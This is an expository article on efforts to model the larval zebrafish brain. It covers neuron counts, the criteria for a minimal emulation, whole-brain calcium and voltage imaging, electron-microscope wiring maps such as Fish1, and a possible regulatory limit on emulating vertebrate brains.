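# Whole-brain models of the larval zebrafish and a vertebrate limit on brain emulation

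## The larval zebrafish and what emulating its brain would mean

The zebrafish (*Danio rerio*) is a small freshwater fish that biologists keep in large numbers to study genetics, development and the nervous system. Its larva, the young fish in roughly its first month, is transparent and a few millimetres long. Researchers can film activity in most of a living larva's brain, then map the same brain synapse by synapse after the animal dies. *A connectomic resource for neural cataloguing and circuit dissection* (Petkova, Januszewski and colleagues, 2025) describes the larva as the only vertebrate model small enough for electron microscopy of the whole brain together with the nerves that enter and leave it.

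This makes the larva the most likely first vertebrate for whole brain emulation, the attempt to build a computer model that reproduces a brain's inner workings as well as its behaviour. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on emulation. Expectations have still risen. In *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, an Allen Institute article, Muir (2026) writes that scientists could re-create the brain function of a small animal within several years. Anton Arkhipov, the researcher pictured in the article, also co-wrote the 2025 report, so the two are not independent opinions.

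### The animal

Researchers give a larva's age in days post-fertilization (dpf). According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the fish measures between 3.5 and 7.8 mm at 5 dpf, and its brain is about 0.4 mm wide, 0.8 mm long and 0.25 mm high. The brain volume they quote, 0.08 cubic millimetres, is the product of these three dimensions, which is the volume of a box around the brain. The tissue itself must take up somewhat less.

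By this age the larva turns to follow moving scenery, swims towards light and reacts to chemical alarm cues. From day 3 or 4 it makes slow swims, fast escape turns in which the body bends into a C, and small J-shaped tail movements that line it up with prey. Hunting starts at 5 dpf, according to *Neural Basis of Number Sense in Larval Zebrafish*, an imaging study of neurons that respond to particular quantities. Sources disagree about when shoaling begins. Zanichelli and colleagues put it at day 9 or 10, and the number-sense study puts it at about day 24. On either date, the fish that researchers usually map, which are five to seven days old, are still solitary.

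Larvae can learn, however. From 5 dpf, they stop responding to a repeated stimulus, and the long-lasting form of this habituation requires the fish to make new proteins, much as learning does in other species. They also learn to move their tails at a light signal and to avoid places where they have received electric shocks.

Larval zebrafish neurons, like mammalian neurons, signal with spikes, which are brief all-or-nothing electrical pulses. Their firing rates vary widely. Motor neurons in the embryo fire in bursts of 40 to 50 spikes a second, some cerebellar cells fire about nine times a second, and certain neurons involved in balance hardly fire at rest. Nobody has a full set of natural firing rates for the larval brain.

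All this is easy to study only for a short time. Pigment blocks the view into ordinary larvae after the first week or two, although mutants without pigment stay clear for longer. Larvae also take in oxygen through the skin until about day 15, so researchers can hold them in a gel under a microscope without paralysing or anaesthetizing them. As the fish matures, its skull turns to bone. Bahramani (2026), in *A 2.5 µm adult Danionella cerebrum atlas joins BrainGlobe*, explains that *Danionella cerebrum*, another tiny fish, never grows bone above its brain, so researchers can image single cells there even in adults. *Danionella* might therefore be the better choice for emulating an adult vertebrate.

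### Why the neuron counts differ

Published counts of neurons in the larval zebrafish brain range from 78,000 to 140,000. BioNumbers' *Number of neurons in larval brain of Zebrafish (168 hours post fertilization)* gives the lowest figure, which it takes from Hill and colleagues' 2003 study of dioxin poisoning. They measured the brain's volume and neuron density at seven days and multiplied the two. Their standard deviation was about 5,700, far too small to explain the difference from the other counts.

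Zanichelli and colleagues give a round figure of 100,000 neurons for a larva about five days old, in a passage that cites Hill's study. They put the number at 10 million, about a hundred times more, in adults of 90 days or older. An emulation of the larva would therefore copy the fish's brain at one early stage, with about one percent of the neurons an adult has.

The two higher counts come from fish brains imaged with electron microscopes and traced by software. Petkova and colleagues found 187,053 cell bodies in a seven-day-old larva. They used synapses to tell neurons from glia, the nervous system's supporting cells. About 110,000 cells received at least one synapse on a dendrite, the part of a neuron that takes in signals. Another 6,000 received none but sent signals to other cells. That makes 116,000 neurons, which the team calls a lower bound because the software often failed to join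 a cell body to its own branches. A neuron cut off from its branches shows no synapses, so it is counted with the glia among the remaining 71,000 cells.

That bound is uncertain. The team estimates that about 15 percent of the synapses its software detected are false, and a single false synapse is enough for a glial cell to be counted as a neuron. The 187,053 cells also include some from the spinal cord and from ganglia, clusters of nerve cells outside the brain, so 116,000 is not strictly a minimum for the brain alone.

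The highest figure, about 140,000, comes from the six-day-old larva in *Fish Fire&Wire*, a project of the Janelia Research Campus, Harvard and Google. Human annotators are still correcting its draft wiring diagram. The figure falls between the 116,000 cells that Petkova and colleagues could confirm as neurons and the 187,053 they found in all. The lowest count comes from seven-day-old fish and the highest from a six-day-old, so age cannot explain the differences. More of the spread comes from whether researchers sampled the tissue or traced it, where they stopped counting along the spinal cord, and what they accepted as a neuron. A count well above 100,000 now looks more likely than 100,000 itself, but it will stay provisional until the proofreading ends.

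### Simulation, emulation and the minimum for an emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish "simulation" from "emulation", which many people use as synonyms. They follow a framework that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set out in 2008. A simulation matches a system's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, but need not reproduce their internal causes. An emulation matches the outputs by reproducing the internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of biophysical detail.

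Their example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model picks up the writer's style and opinions and can produce convincing new entries. But a diary holds far less information than the writer's brain, and a great many brains could have produced the same pages. If the model is asked about a childhood memory the writer never recorded, it will most likely invent one. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory, or find that there was none.

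Good outputs alone therefore cannot show which kind of model one has. Even if a virtual fish swam exactly like a real one, an inspector would have to look at how it was built to tell. An emulation also works only "at a chosen level", so it always leaves something out. A modeller who works at the level of neurons and synapses, for example, chooses to ignore most of the chemistry inside the cell. Zanichelli and colleagues treat the right level as an open empirical question that researchers can answer only by building models and comparing them with animals.

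To give the word a floor, they propose a "minimal brain emulation". Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the website that accompanies their report, list what such a model must have:

- approximately all the neurons of the brain;
- an accurate connectome, meaning a map of the neurons and the synapses between them, to constrain how the model's neurons connect;
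- a diversity of cell types, where a simpler model might use one generic neuron throughout;
- at least point neurons, which treat each cell as a single point that adds up its inputs and fires a spike when the total passes a threshold, with no account of the cell's shape;
- a timescale fine enough to follow spikes, which rules out models that advance in steps of a second or even a few hundred milliseconds.

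These five conditions are minimum requirements. A model could meet them all and still make poor predictions about the fish, because its faithfulness to the animal is measured separately.

The website's minimum leaves out plasticity (whether connections change with experience) and neuromodulation (the action of chemicals such as dopamine that alter how whole circuits respond), although the same team grades models on both in the full report. It doesn't require a body either. A minimal emulation of the larva could thus be a disembodied brain with fixed synapses, unable to form a lasting memory. The report's companion article, *Building Brains on a Computer* (Asimov Press), sets a stricter standard. It acknowledges that no official list of components exists but argues that any viable emulation needs plasticity, modulatory systems such as hormones, and some cells that are not neurons. It also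 says that no existing model has everything on this longer list. Anyone writing a rule about emulation will have to choose between the two standards, and the website's covers far more models.

The threshold for "whole brain" is also unsettled. In the PDF of the report, a model qualifies if it includes at least 90 percent of the brain's neurons. On the website, the figure is 95 percent of neurons, across 95 percent of the brain's volume. Uncertainty about the total number of neurons adds to this difference. If the total is 100,000, a model needs 90,000 to meet the looser threshold. If it is 140,000, a model needs 126,000 for the looser threshold and 133,000 for the stricter one. A model with 100,000 neurons would therefore be complete under the lower count but include only 71 percent of the brain's neurons under the higher one.

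### Between the worm, the fly and the mouse

Zanichelli and colleagues compare five species, and their figures give an idea of scale.

| Animal | Neurons | Brain volume | Vertebrate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*), adult | about 300 | 0.002 mm³ (whole body) | no |
| Zebrafish larva, 5–7 dpf | about 100,000 | 0.08 mm³ | yes |
| Fruit fly, adult | about 140,000 | 0.04 mm³ | no |
| Mouse, adult | about 70 million | 420–460 mm³ | yes |
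| Human, adult | about 86 billion | 1–1.5 million mm³ | yes |

The larval zebrafish has about as many neurons as a fruit fly. FlyWire, the consortium that mapped the brain of an adult female fruit fly, has proofread 139,255 neurons, almost the same as the newest count for the fish. Google Research's *Open datasets* lists more than 166,000 for a male fly, but that total includes the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. A mouse has 500 to 700 times as many neurons as the larva, depending on which count of the larva is used, and seven times as many as an adult zebrafish.

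The larval zebrafish has a small version of the vertebrate brain, whereas the nervous systems of worms and flies, which are invertebrates, have evolved separately from ours for more than half a billion years. Petkova and colleagues sorted the larva's cells into regions such as the pallium, the upper part of the forebrain from which the cortex develops in mammals. They also traced the long-range connections of a cluster of midbrain neurons that they regard as analogous to the periaqueductal grey, a mammalian region involved in responses to threat. Zanichelli and colleagues consider this resemblance the larva's main scientific attraction. They concede that the larva has little clinical or industrial use but argue that a full model of one vertebrate brain could validate the whole approach.

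A limit based on the distinction between invertebrates and vertebrates would therefore separate animals by ancestry, even though the fly and the larval zebrafish have brains of about the same size. It would allow emulation of the fly's brain but not the fish's. Whether that is sensible depends on what the fish can feel that the fly cannot, or on how confident anyone can be about what either animal feels.

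### Nociception, pain and sentience

Three terms from the study of animal minds are easy to confuse. Nociception is the detection of harmful stimuli and the response to them, whether or not the animal feels anything. Pain is an unpleasant experience associated with actual or threatened injury. Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pain.

A larva that learns to avoid the place where it received a shock has shown nociception and a memory of the shock, but this behaviour does not establish whether it feels pain. A fairly simple circuit could produce the same avoidance without any feeling, and an animal that did suffer would act in the same way. The same problem applies to an emulation, which reproduces the causes of behaviour down to some level of detail. Nobody has established whether feeling, if the fish has any, depends on causes at that level or on something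 the modellers left out.

Most of the technical literature does not address this. Zanichelli and colleagues say they do not examine the ethics of emulation or questions of consciousness. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, acknowledge that a mechanistic simulation of a whole brain would raise questions about moral status, but they have a human brain in mind. A larval zebrafish brain is likely to be emulated before a human one. Zanichelli and colleagues also want researchers to use the larva, along with the worm and the fly, to work out which biological details an emulation needs before anyone spends heavily on mammals.

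Lawmakers who wanted to prevent artificial sentience could adopt a vertebrate limit, a rule that restricts the emulation of vertebrate brains but not invertebrate ones. Would emulation then stop at this fish, and if it did, what benefits would the world lose or what harms would it avoid?

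## Recording activity across the whole brain

To judge whether a model reproduces a fish's brain, researchers need a record of the real brain's activity. Electrodes detect single spikes but are poorly suited to the larva. The review *Voltage imaging in zebrafish using high-speed light-sheet microscopy* (Böhm, Wang and Kawashima, 2026) compares an electrode 20 micrometres wide in the larva's brain to one 3 mm wide in a human brain. The larva's neurons are only about 5 micrometres across, and small movements of the tissue pull them away from the electrode.

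Researchers therefore film the brain from outside. Most use calcium imaging, in which neurons carry a protein that glows when calcium enters the cell. Google Research's *ZAPBench* project page describes the larval zebrafish as the only vertebrate in which researchers can record activity across the whole brain and distinguish single cells.

### One recording, step by step

*ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025) describes one such recording in unusual detail. The team, from Google, Janelia and Harvard, filmed a single larva six days after fertilization.

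The fish came from a line genetically modified to make GCaMP7f, a calcium indicator. When a neuron fires, calcium flows into the cell and binds to the indicator, which then gives off more green light under a blue laser. The indicator was in the neurons' nuclei. This made tightly packed cells easier to tell apart, but calcium rises and falls more slowly in the nucleus than in the rest of the cell.

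Next, the team fixed the fish in agarose, a clear gel. In some experiments the tail stays free so a camera can film the fish trying to swim. Lueckmann and colleagues write in their main text that this fish could move its tail, but the protocol in their appendix begins by paralysing the fish with a toxin. The protocol is probably right, because it also describes glass pipettes attached to the tail by suction, which recorded signals from the motor nerves. Böhm and colleagues describe the same setup for other paralysed larvae. The fish sends commands to swim but its muscles do not respond, which researchers call fictive swimming.

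These commands controlled a virtual scene. A projector showed moving stripes beneath the fish, which Lückmann and Januszewski (2025), in *Improving brain models with ZAPBench*, liken to the shadows that waves cast on a sandy riverbed. Larvae swim along with such stripes as if to hold their place in a current. Whenever the nerve signal passed a threshold, a computer changed the speed of the stripes:

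stimulus velocity = drift speed − gain × swim power

If the gain doubles, a larva needs half the effort to shift the scene by the same amount, and it soon adjusts how hard it swims.

The microscope swept two blue laser beams into thin horizontal sheets of light, one from the fish's left and one from the front, between its eyes. A camera above photographed the lit plane, then the lenses moved up 4 micrometres and the camera photographed the next one. A full set of 72 planes took 914 milliseconds, about 13 milliseconds per plane. The side laser switched off as it passed the eye, to avoid exciting the retina.

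Over two hours the brain shifted and changed shape, so neurons moved from their original positions. The team had taken a sharper reference scan at the start. Software first shifted each later scan to line up with the reference, then matched small blocks of tissue and warped the scan as if it were an elastic mesh. Small local errors may remain, partly because the brain was still growing, and the team saw a few cells appear and migrate.

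Annotators outlined 2,176 neurons by hand and trained a neural network on these examples. The network marked 82,536 candidates. The team then discarded small fragments, cells in layers with imaging faults and 113 objects outside the brain, which left 71,721. Nobody proofread these outlines, so a few will contain two cells or only part of one.

The last step turns brightness into an activity trace:

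ΔF/F = (F − F0) / F0

F is the brightness at a given moment and F0 is the baseline, which the team set at the 8th percentile of brightness over about six minutes. If the baseline is 200 and the brightness rises to 260, ΔF/F is 0.3. Dividing by the baseline makes cells comparable even when some carry more indicator than others. Software calculated ΔF/F for every voxel, the three-dimensional equivalent of a pixel, and averaged the results within each cell.

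### How several spikes become one signal

A spike lasts a few milliseconds at most, but the calcium glow outlasts it by far. Suppose, for illustration, that each spike adds 0.1 to ΔF/F at once and that the glow then decays with a time constant of one second, which means that it falls to about 37 percent of its value each second. The microscope measures the cell once a second. Here are three ways the cell might fire between two measurements:

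| Spikes within the second | ΔF/F at the end of the second | One second later |
|---|---|---|
| Five, evenly spaced, at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 s | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Five in a burst, 0.02 s apart, starting at 0.40 s | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Four in a burst, 0.02 s apart, starting at 0.64 s | 0.29 | 0.11 |

The first cell fires steadily at five spikes a second, and the other two fire at 50 a second during their bursts, as motor neurons in the embryo do. In the recording all three look the same. Waiting doesn't help, because glows that have reached the same level fade together. Real indicators respond less neatly than this, and noise makes the problem worse.

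Lueckmann and colleagues describe their recording as a smoothed version of the brain's electrical activity, sampled at a rate about a hundred times lower than the fastest known firing in zebrafish. A minimal brain emulation has to run at the timescale of spikes, but calcium recordings can test only whether its output matches them after smoothing. Models with quite different spikes could pass this test.

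### From the first whole-brain films to ZAPBench

Ahrens and colleagues published the first light-sheet recordings of nearly the whole larval brain in 2013. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, they recorded about 80,000 neurons at one scan a second. In the news article *Fish Brain on Film*, Cossins made the slightly stronger claim that the team had recorded nearly every neuron. A year later, Vladimirov and colleagues at Janelia made such recordings while the fish responded to what it saw, as The Scientist's *Zebrafish Brain in Action* reported. ZAPBench uses their microscope design and virtual-reality method.

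Faster methods existed early on, but they distinguished fewer cells or covered less of the brain. *Simultaneous whole-animal 3D-imaging of neuronal activity using light field microscopy* (2014) describes a microscope that captures the whole brain in one 50-millisecond exposure, from which a computer reconstructs the depth. This method picked out 5,379 signals, most from single neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a later light-sheet design that reached almost 26 scans a second but covered only 6 percent of the brain.

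ZAPBench added a long, carefully processed and public recording of a fish whose wiring the same collaboration is now mapping, though its scans were not much faster than those of the 2013 method. The recording contains 7,879 scans taken over two hours, at 914 milliseconds each. The raw scans measure 2048 × 1328 × 72 voxels. For models that work directly on the video, they are cropped to 2048 × 1152 × 72, or about 170 million voxels per scan. Reducing the recording to one activity trace per neuron leaves about 565 million numbers, which researchers use to test models that predict future brain activity from past activity.

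The fish went through nine conditions:

| Condition | What the fish saw | What the team wanted to probe |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | Forward-drifting stripes that responded strongly or weakly to swimming, switching every 30 s | Adjustment of swimming effort |
| Dots | Flickering dots, which at times all drifted together | Decisions based on accumulating evidence |
| Flash | Light and dark in turn, 30 s each | Startle responses |
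| Taxis | Light or dark on the left and right separately | Movement towards light |
| Turning | Stripes moving forward, left, right or backward, with pauses | Turning |
| Position | A one-second push, a delay of 3, 6 or 9 s, then 30 s of moving stripes | Return to an earlier position |
| Open loop | Stripes that drifted for 15 minutes whatever the fish did | Giving up when swimming has no effect |
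| Rotation | Rotating stripes that reversed every 30 s | Responses to rotation |
| Dark | Nothing | Spontaneous activity |

All nine conditions involve vision or its absence. The team did not test smell, touch, hearing, hunger or the company of other fish, and it warns that a model trained on this larva will probably do worse on another. The recording also contains stripes of noise about as wide as a cell, which the team could not remove without risking the loss of real signal. Light scattered from one cell can leak into the trace of its neighbour.

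Zanichelli and colleagues think the recording covers 70 to 80 percent of the fish's neurons, which fits a total of about 100,000. If the total is 140,000, as Janelia's draft count suggests, it covers 51 percent. Both estimates fall short of even the looser threshold of 90 percent for a whole brain. Many of the missing cells are on the underside of the brain, too deep for the microscope.

### Infrared light and freely swimming fish

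The blue laser is a problem because the fish can see it. Even when the beam avoids the eyes, some of its light scatters into them, and the brain responds to that light as well as to the stimulus.

Two-photon microscopy avoids this with infrared light, which larvae cannot see. The indicator glows only where a molecule absorbs two infrared photons at almost the same instant. This rarely happens, so the image is dim and the microscope has to scan slowly. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a two-photon recording of 52,000 neurons, spread over 80 percent of the brain's volume, at one scan a second. *Fast whole-brain imaging of seizures in zebrafish larvae by two-photon light-sheet microscopy* (2020) reports five scans a second, five times the previous best rate, while keeping the laser at low intensity. Intensity matters because the eyes absorb infrared light, and too much can kill the fish.

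A fish stuck in gel cannot hunt, so some laboratories record larvae as they swim. Larvae move in bursts of up to 10 cm a second and can spin at 600 degrees a second. In the time the ZAPBench microscope takes to image a single plane, a larva at top speed would travel about 1.3 mm, which is more than the length of its brain. Researchers keep the fish in view by moving the stage beneath it or by steering the image with mirrors. A moving stage disturbs the animal, which then swims less often, more slowly and over shorter distances. The chambers are also shallow, which restricts hunting because larvae prefer to strike at prey from below. Even with perfect tracking, calcium indicators would be too slow to follow the rapid decisions a larva makes while hunting.

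### Filming voltage

A voltage indicator sits in the cell's outer membrane and changes brightness with the voltage there, so it can reveal individual spikes. In the living fish, a spike changes the brightness by only about 10 percent, while calcium signals often exceed 50 percent, and the camera has only milliseconds to record the change. Böhm and colleagues calculate that the camera must collect 10,000 photons from a neuron in each frame to reduce random noise to 1 percent. The illumination needed to produce that many photons bleaches the indicator.

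In *Imaging the voltage of neurons distributed across entire brains of larval zebrafish*, a 2023 preprint from MIT, Wang, Zhang and colleagues reported recording neurons' voltage at the scale of the whole brain. Zanichelli and colleagues say the recordings covered 25,000 to 33,000 neurons at more than 200 scans a second and came from one fish.

The peer-reviewed version reports fewer neurons from more fish. In *Voltage imaging of neurons distributed across entire brains of larval zebrafish*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) filmed eight larvae, analysed four, and found 12,935 to 19,039 probable neurons in each of those four. The review by Böhm and colleagues, co-written by Zeguan Wang and published five months before the final paper, repeats the earlier figure of more than 25,000.

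The team reached 200.8 scans a second by keeping the heavy lens still and changing the focus with a mirror weighing about a hundredth of a gram. Two fast cameras shared the image. Before the analysis, software excluded 8 to 41 percent of the cells in each fish because passing blood cells had bent the laser light and produced false flickers that resembled spikes.

The recordings from the four fish yielded, on average, about 20 percent of the brain's neurons if a larva has 78,000, the lowest published count, or 11 percent if it has 140,000. The abstract gives the yield as about a quarter of all neurons, but only the best fish reached that share, and only if the lowest count is correct.

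The method also misses some spikes. The indicator responds in about half a millisecond, but the microscope images each cell only once every 5 milliseconds, so a short spike can fall between two images. When Wang and colleagues filmed one plane at 1,000 frames a second and then kept only every fifth frame, they lost an average of 30 percent of the spikes. In a simulation with a slower indicator, almost all the spikes were still detected, but that indicator is dimmer. Other groups are trying different indicators. Cho, Eom and colleagues (2026) used a fully genetically encoded one in *Three-dimensional voltage imaging in live larval zebrafish brains*, whereas the MIT team's needs an added dye.

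Recording duration is a harder limit. Most of the MIT trials lasted 35 seconds and the longest lasted 200, and the indicator lost half its brightness after about 210 seconds. The laser was about 33 times as powerful as in whole-brain calcium imaging, although the team found no significant increase in markers of cell damage. Voltage imaging yields about 40 times as many measurements per second as ZAPBench, but a 35-second trial still yields only a fifth as many as ZAPBench's two-hour calcium recording.

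One of the experiments shows why the extra speed matters. When the team shone ultraviolet light at the fish from one side, neurons in the optic tectum, the main visual area of the midbrain, fired in a sequence that took about 200 milliseconds. Neurons near the outer edge fired before those near the middle. The order held on both sides of the brain in three fish and on one side in the fourth. A single scan by ZAPBench's microscope takes about four times as long as the entire sequence.

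### What no recording captures

Nobody has yet recorded every spike of every neuron in a larva, even for a second. Calcium imaging covers most of the brain but doesn't show single spikes, while voltage imaging shows most spikes but only in a minority of neurons. Someone building an emulation could try to combine the two kinds of recording, but they come from different fish, and zebrafish brains are not wired identically.

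Recordings also miss most chemical signals. Sensors for several transmitters, including glutamate, dopamine and noradrenaline, work in zebrafish, but each detects only one chemical. The zebrafish brain also uses more than 100 neuropeptides, small proteins that neurons release and can change how other cells behave. Zanichelli and colleagues describe sensors for these as an unsolved problem. Two identical calcium recordings could therefore come from brains in different chemical states, which would respond differently to the next stimulus.

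Recordings are also short. Lueckmann and colleagues stopped after two hours because the laser light harms the tissue. Two hours is long enough for a larva to adjust its swimming or give up, but too short to capture a night's sleep or track how a memory changes over days. Recordings of this length therefore provide little evidence for checking whether an emulation learns as the fish does.

### Why watching is not enough

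Suppose that neuron A brightens shortly before neuron B. A may have excited B, or a third neuron may have excited both and reached A first. At one scan per second, the recording often can't show which of them fired first. A model that assumes A drives B could predict the recorded activity well and still be wrong about what B would do if A were silent. Such a model would simulate the circuit without emulating it. Zanichelli and colleagues note that passive recordings are often compatible with many different settings of the same model.

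To establish causation, researchers have to intervene in the brain. Böhm and colleagues describe a study of neurons that release serotonin. Voltage imaging showed that these cells fall silent when the larva starts to swim and rebound afterwards if the scene moves as expected. GABA, a transmitter that inhibits neurons, arrived at the moment of silence. This was only a correlation, but when the researchers destroyed the GABA-releasing neurons nearby, both the silence and the rebound weakened.

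Optogenetics lets researchers switch chosen neurons on or off reversibly. They give the neurons a light-sensitive protein, then control them with light while watching the rest of the brain or the fish's behaviour. In larvae, researchers have identified neurons that move the eyes, promote sleep, steer a turn or stop a swim, and others that contribute to movements in response to harmful stimuli. In 2024, Chai and colleagues combined optogenetics with whole-brain calcium imaging in freely swimming larvae, stimulating selected brain regions whenever the fish paused.

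Researchers still usually stimulate regions rather than single neurons. Ordinary light scatters, excites cells above and below the intended ones and is visible to the fish. Two-photon stimulation is more precise, but Zanichelli and colleagues say it cannot yet control single neurons reliably.

Some researchers want to measure an "effectome", a map of how strongly each neuron influences the others. Even if they could stimulate only the neuron they intended to, time would be a serious obstacle. If each test took ten seconds, stimulating 100,000 neurons once each would take more than eleven days without a break. A two-hour session would cover only 720 neurons, so researchers would have to pool results from well over a hundred fish, whose brains differ. Zanichelli and colleagues suggest using a wiring diagram to decide which tests to do first.

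## Mapping the wiring of the whole brain

A wiring diagram rules out some explanations that a recording leaves open. If neuron A brightens just before neuron B but forms no synapse on it, any influence of A on B must take another route, perhaps through a third neuron. Researchers look for synapses with electron microscopes because the finest branches of a neuron are about 50 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) across, around a tenth of the wavelength of green light. The method requires a dead fish cut into thousands of slices.

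### From fish to images

In *Whole-brain serial-section electron microscopy in larval zebrafish*, Hildebrand, Cicconet and colleagues (2017) describe how they prepared a larva five and a half days old. Skin and membranes kept preservative from reaching the brain, so the researchers anaesthetized the fish and cut these layers away, which took a minute or two. They left the fish overnight in formaldehyde and glutaraldehyde, which link proteins together and hold the cells' structures in place. Next they stained the tissue with compounds of osmium and uranium, heavy metals that make membranes visible under an electron beam. Finally, they replaced the water with resin and hardened the resin at 60 °C for two to three days.

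A machine with a diamond knife cut the block into slices about 60 nanometres thick and collected them on a long tape. In tests the knife had cut unevenly where tissue met bare resin, so the team packed mouse brain tissue around the fish. They cut across the fish rather than horizontally because most nerve fibres run from head to tail and are easier to follow when the knife crosses them. This took about two and a half times as many slices. The team lost 244 of the 18,207 slices, but never two in a row.

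The microscope photographs each slice in small tiles, which software joins into one image. The software then stacks the slices, shifting and stretching each one to match its neighbours, because preparation and cutting distort the tissue.

### From images to neurons

The next step, segmentation, assigns each voxel to a cell. Many laboratories use flood-filling networks, which are neural networks that trace one cell at a time. The network starts from a point inside a neuron and estimates which voxels in a small block around that point belong to the same cell. It then moves to the edge of the filled region and repeats the estimate there. The region spreads along the neuron's branches until it meets the cell's membrane on all sides.

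The software can wrongly split a branch from its cell or merge two cells that are separate in the animal. Merges do more harm because they create false connections, and they are harder to undo. Teams therefore tune the software to avoid merges and accept many splits. Petkova and colleagues, who mapped the seven-day-old larva with at least 116,000 neurons, began with small pieces that almost never contained parts of two cells. They then used software again to join pieces that seemed to belong together.

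Other networks detect synapses by finding places where a cluster of vesicles, the small packets of transmitter, in one cell lies next to a thickened patch of membrane on another. Software then matches each side of the synapse to a neuron, if the branch is still attached to its cell body.

People correct the remaining errors. In CAVE, the online tool that Petkova and colleagues use, a proofreader can join two pieces or break a wrong link without redrawing the pieces, and everyone else working on the brain sees the change. A project on this scale would be impractical without automatic segmentation. In one comparison on larval zebrafish neurons, tracing a cell by hand took about 58 hours, including the repeat tracings needed for accuracy, while proofreading the software's version took about one hour.

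### The first whole brains, 2017 to 2022

Hildebrand and colleagues imaged the whole brain, but not finely enough to trace most of its wiring. To save time and storage, they imaged the same slices at several resolutions. The whole-brain images had voxels of 18.8 × 18.8 × 60 nanometres. They used 4-nanometre pixels only in selected places, where they could identify synapses.

At the coarser resolution they could follow myelinated axons, the thick output fibres with a fatty insulating sheath. They traced 2,589 segments, with a combined length of about 40 cm, and followed 834 of them to a cell body. Petkova and colleagues later traced 51 metres of branches in their own fish and estimated that this was a fifth of the total, which implies about 250 metres of wiring in a larval brain. By that measure, the 2017 map covered less than 0.2 percent of the wiring.

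Zanichelli and colleagues credit Svara and colleagues with the first big advance on this, in 2022. Svara's team imaged the brain of a five-day-old larva, apart from the retinas, at a resolution high enough to show synapses. The voxels were 14 × 14 × 25 nanometres, less than a quarter of the volume of Hildebrand's. The team photographed the surface of the block, shaved off 25 nanometres and photographed the fresh surface, instead of collecting slices. This keeps the images well aligned but destroys the tissue, so it can't be imaged again at higher resolution. Software has segmented this brain and detected its synapses, but Zanichelli and colleagues expected in 2025 that the proofreading would take a few more years.

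### Fish1

Petkova and colleagues named their dataset Fish1. Its voxels measure 4 × 4 × 30 nanometres, a tenth of the volume of those in the 2022 images. The electron-microscope data take up 370 terabytes. Zanichelli and colleagues give the size of the 2022 dataset as about 15 terabytes.

Software found 29.5 million synapses from axons to dendrites, and another 9.5 million between axons, in the 187,053 cell bodies and the tissue around them. The team estimates that about 15 percent are false. If that rate holds for the axon-to-dendrite synapses, about 25 million of them are real, or a little over 200 for each of the 116,000 confirmed neurons.

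The automatic version contains no fully reconstructed neurons. The software reconstructed dendrites much better than axons, which are longer and thinner. In a typical brain region, it could match the receiving side of just over 30 percent of synapses to a cell body, but the sending side of fewer than 2 percent. If success on the two sides were independent, both neurons would be identified at only about 0.6 percent of synapses, or some 180,000 out of 29.5 million. Most of the rest of the wiring is in more than seven million loose pieces of axon. So Fish1 shows where synapses are across the whole brain, but someone has to proofread the reconstruction to trace a circuit.

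Fish1 is distinctive because it marks many neurons as excitatory or inhibitory. Excitatory neurons make the cells they contact more likely to fire, and inhibitory neurons make them less likely to. In mammals, researchers can often tell excitatory synapses from inhibitory ones by their shape, but the same rules don't apply in zebrafish. The team therefore used a fish with two fluorescent labels, one in neurons that release glutamate, the main excitatory transmitter, and one in neurons that release GABA, the main inhibitory transmitter. They photographed the living fish with a light microscope and later matched the labeled cells to the electron-microscope images, checking 70,000 overlays by eye.

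This identified 41,175 neurons, about 70 percent of the neurons the team thinks carried either label. The paper lists 26,915 excitatory and 14,510 inhibitory cells, 250 more in total than the 41,175. Cells that carried both labels could explain the difference, though the team saw very few of these.

The team also used the labelled cells to train a network that classifies single synapses by their appearance, with 83 percent accuracy. To improve on this, they pooled the evidence along each piece of axon, assuming that all its synapses release the same main transmitter, a rule of thumb called Dale's principle. Four synapses that all look excitatory give an 87 percent probability that the axon is excitatory. An even mix suggests that the axon releases something else, such as serotonin. The team classified 2.6 million loose axon pieces this way, although the labels on short pieces remain fairly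 uncertain.

### A circuit that the map confirmed

Larvae can add up weak signs of visual motion for several seconds before they turn. Earlier models explained this with groups of hindbrain neurons that excite one another and so keep a signal going. For the fish to choose a direction, each side of the brain would also have to inhibit the other, but nobody knew whether the wiring these models required existed.

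Petkova and colleagues began with 20 randomly chosen neurons in the relevant area on the right side. Seven had axons that stayed on that side, and 11 had axons that crossed to the other. They traced the inputs and outputs of four of the seven through several layers of the network, covering 915 neurons and 1,652 synapses that people had checked by hand. Consistent with the models, the neurons whose axons stayed on one side got their strongest excitatory input from one another, and the crossing neurons were almost all inhibitory.

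This is good evidence that researchers can use the map to test ideas about how a circuit works, but weaker evidence that anyone could have worked out the behaviour from the wiring alone. The team knew what the circuit did before tracing it, and the diagram does not show that signals last for seconds.

Fish1 has been public since June 2025, but the paper describing it, *A connectomic resource for neural cataloguing and circuit dissection* by Petkova and colleagues, is still a preprint, meaning it has not passed peer review. The Zuse Institute Berlin, which employs one of the co-authors, lists the paper as under review, and Google's catalogue lists it only as a preprint. Harvard lets anyone with a Google account browse the data and gives editing rights on request.

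### Firing and wiring from one fish

Fish1 has no recording of brain activity to go with its wiring, but a smaller dataset, Fish1.5, has both. Harvard and partners in Paris and Konstanz filmed part of a seven-day-old larva's brain, from the middle of the optic tectum to the front of the hindbrain, while the fish watched moving dots and stripes. They then imaged the same tissue with an electron microscope and found 62,745 cell bodies, 15,017 of which they had filmed.

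*Fish Fire&Wire* aims to do this for the whole brain. Its six-day-old larva is the same fish used in the ZAPBench recording, and a draft count found about 140,000 neurons. The images also include glia, blood vessels, sense organs and the nerve endings on muscles, so researchers should be able to trace a signal from the skin or eye to a movement.

| Fish | Age | Brain activity from the same fish | Tracing |
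|---|---|---|---|
| Hildebrand and colleagues, 2017 | 5.5 dpf | None in response to stimuli | 2,589 myelinated axon segments |
| Svara and colleagues, 2022 | 5 dpf | About 200 neurons matched | Several hundred neurons at publication |
| Fish1, 2025 | 7 dpf | None | About 1,500 cells proofread for the paper |
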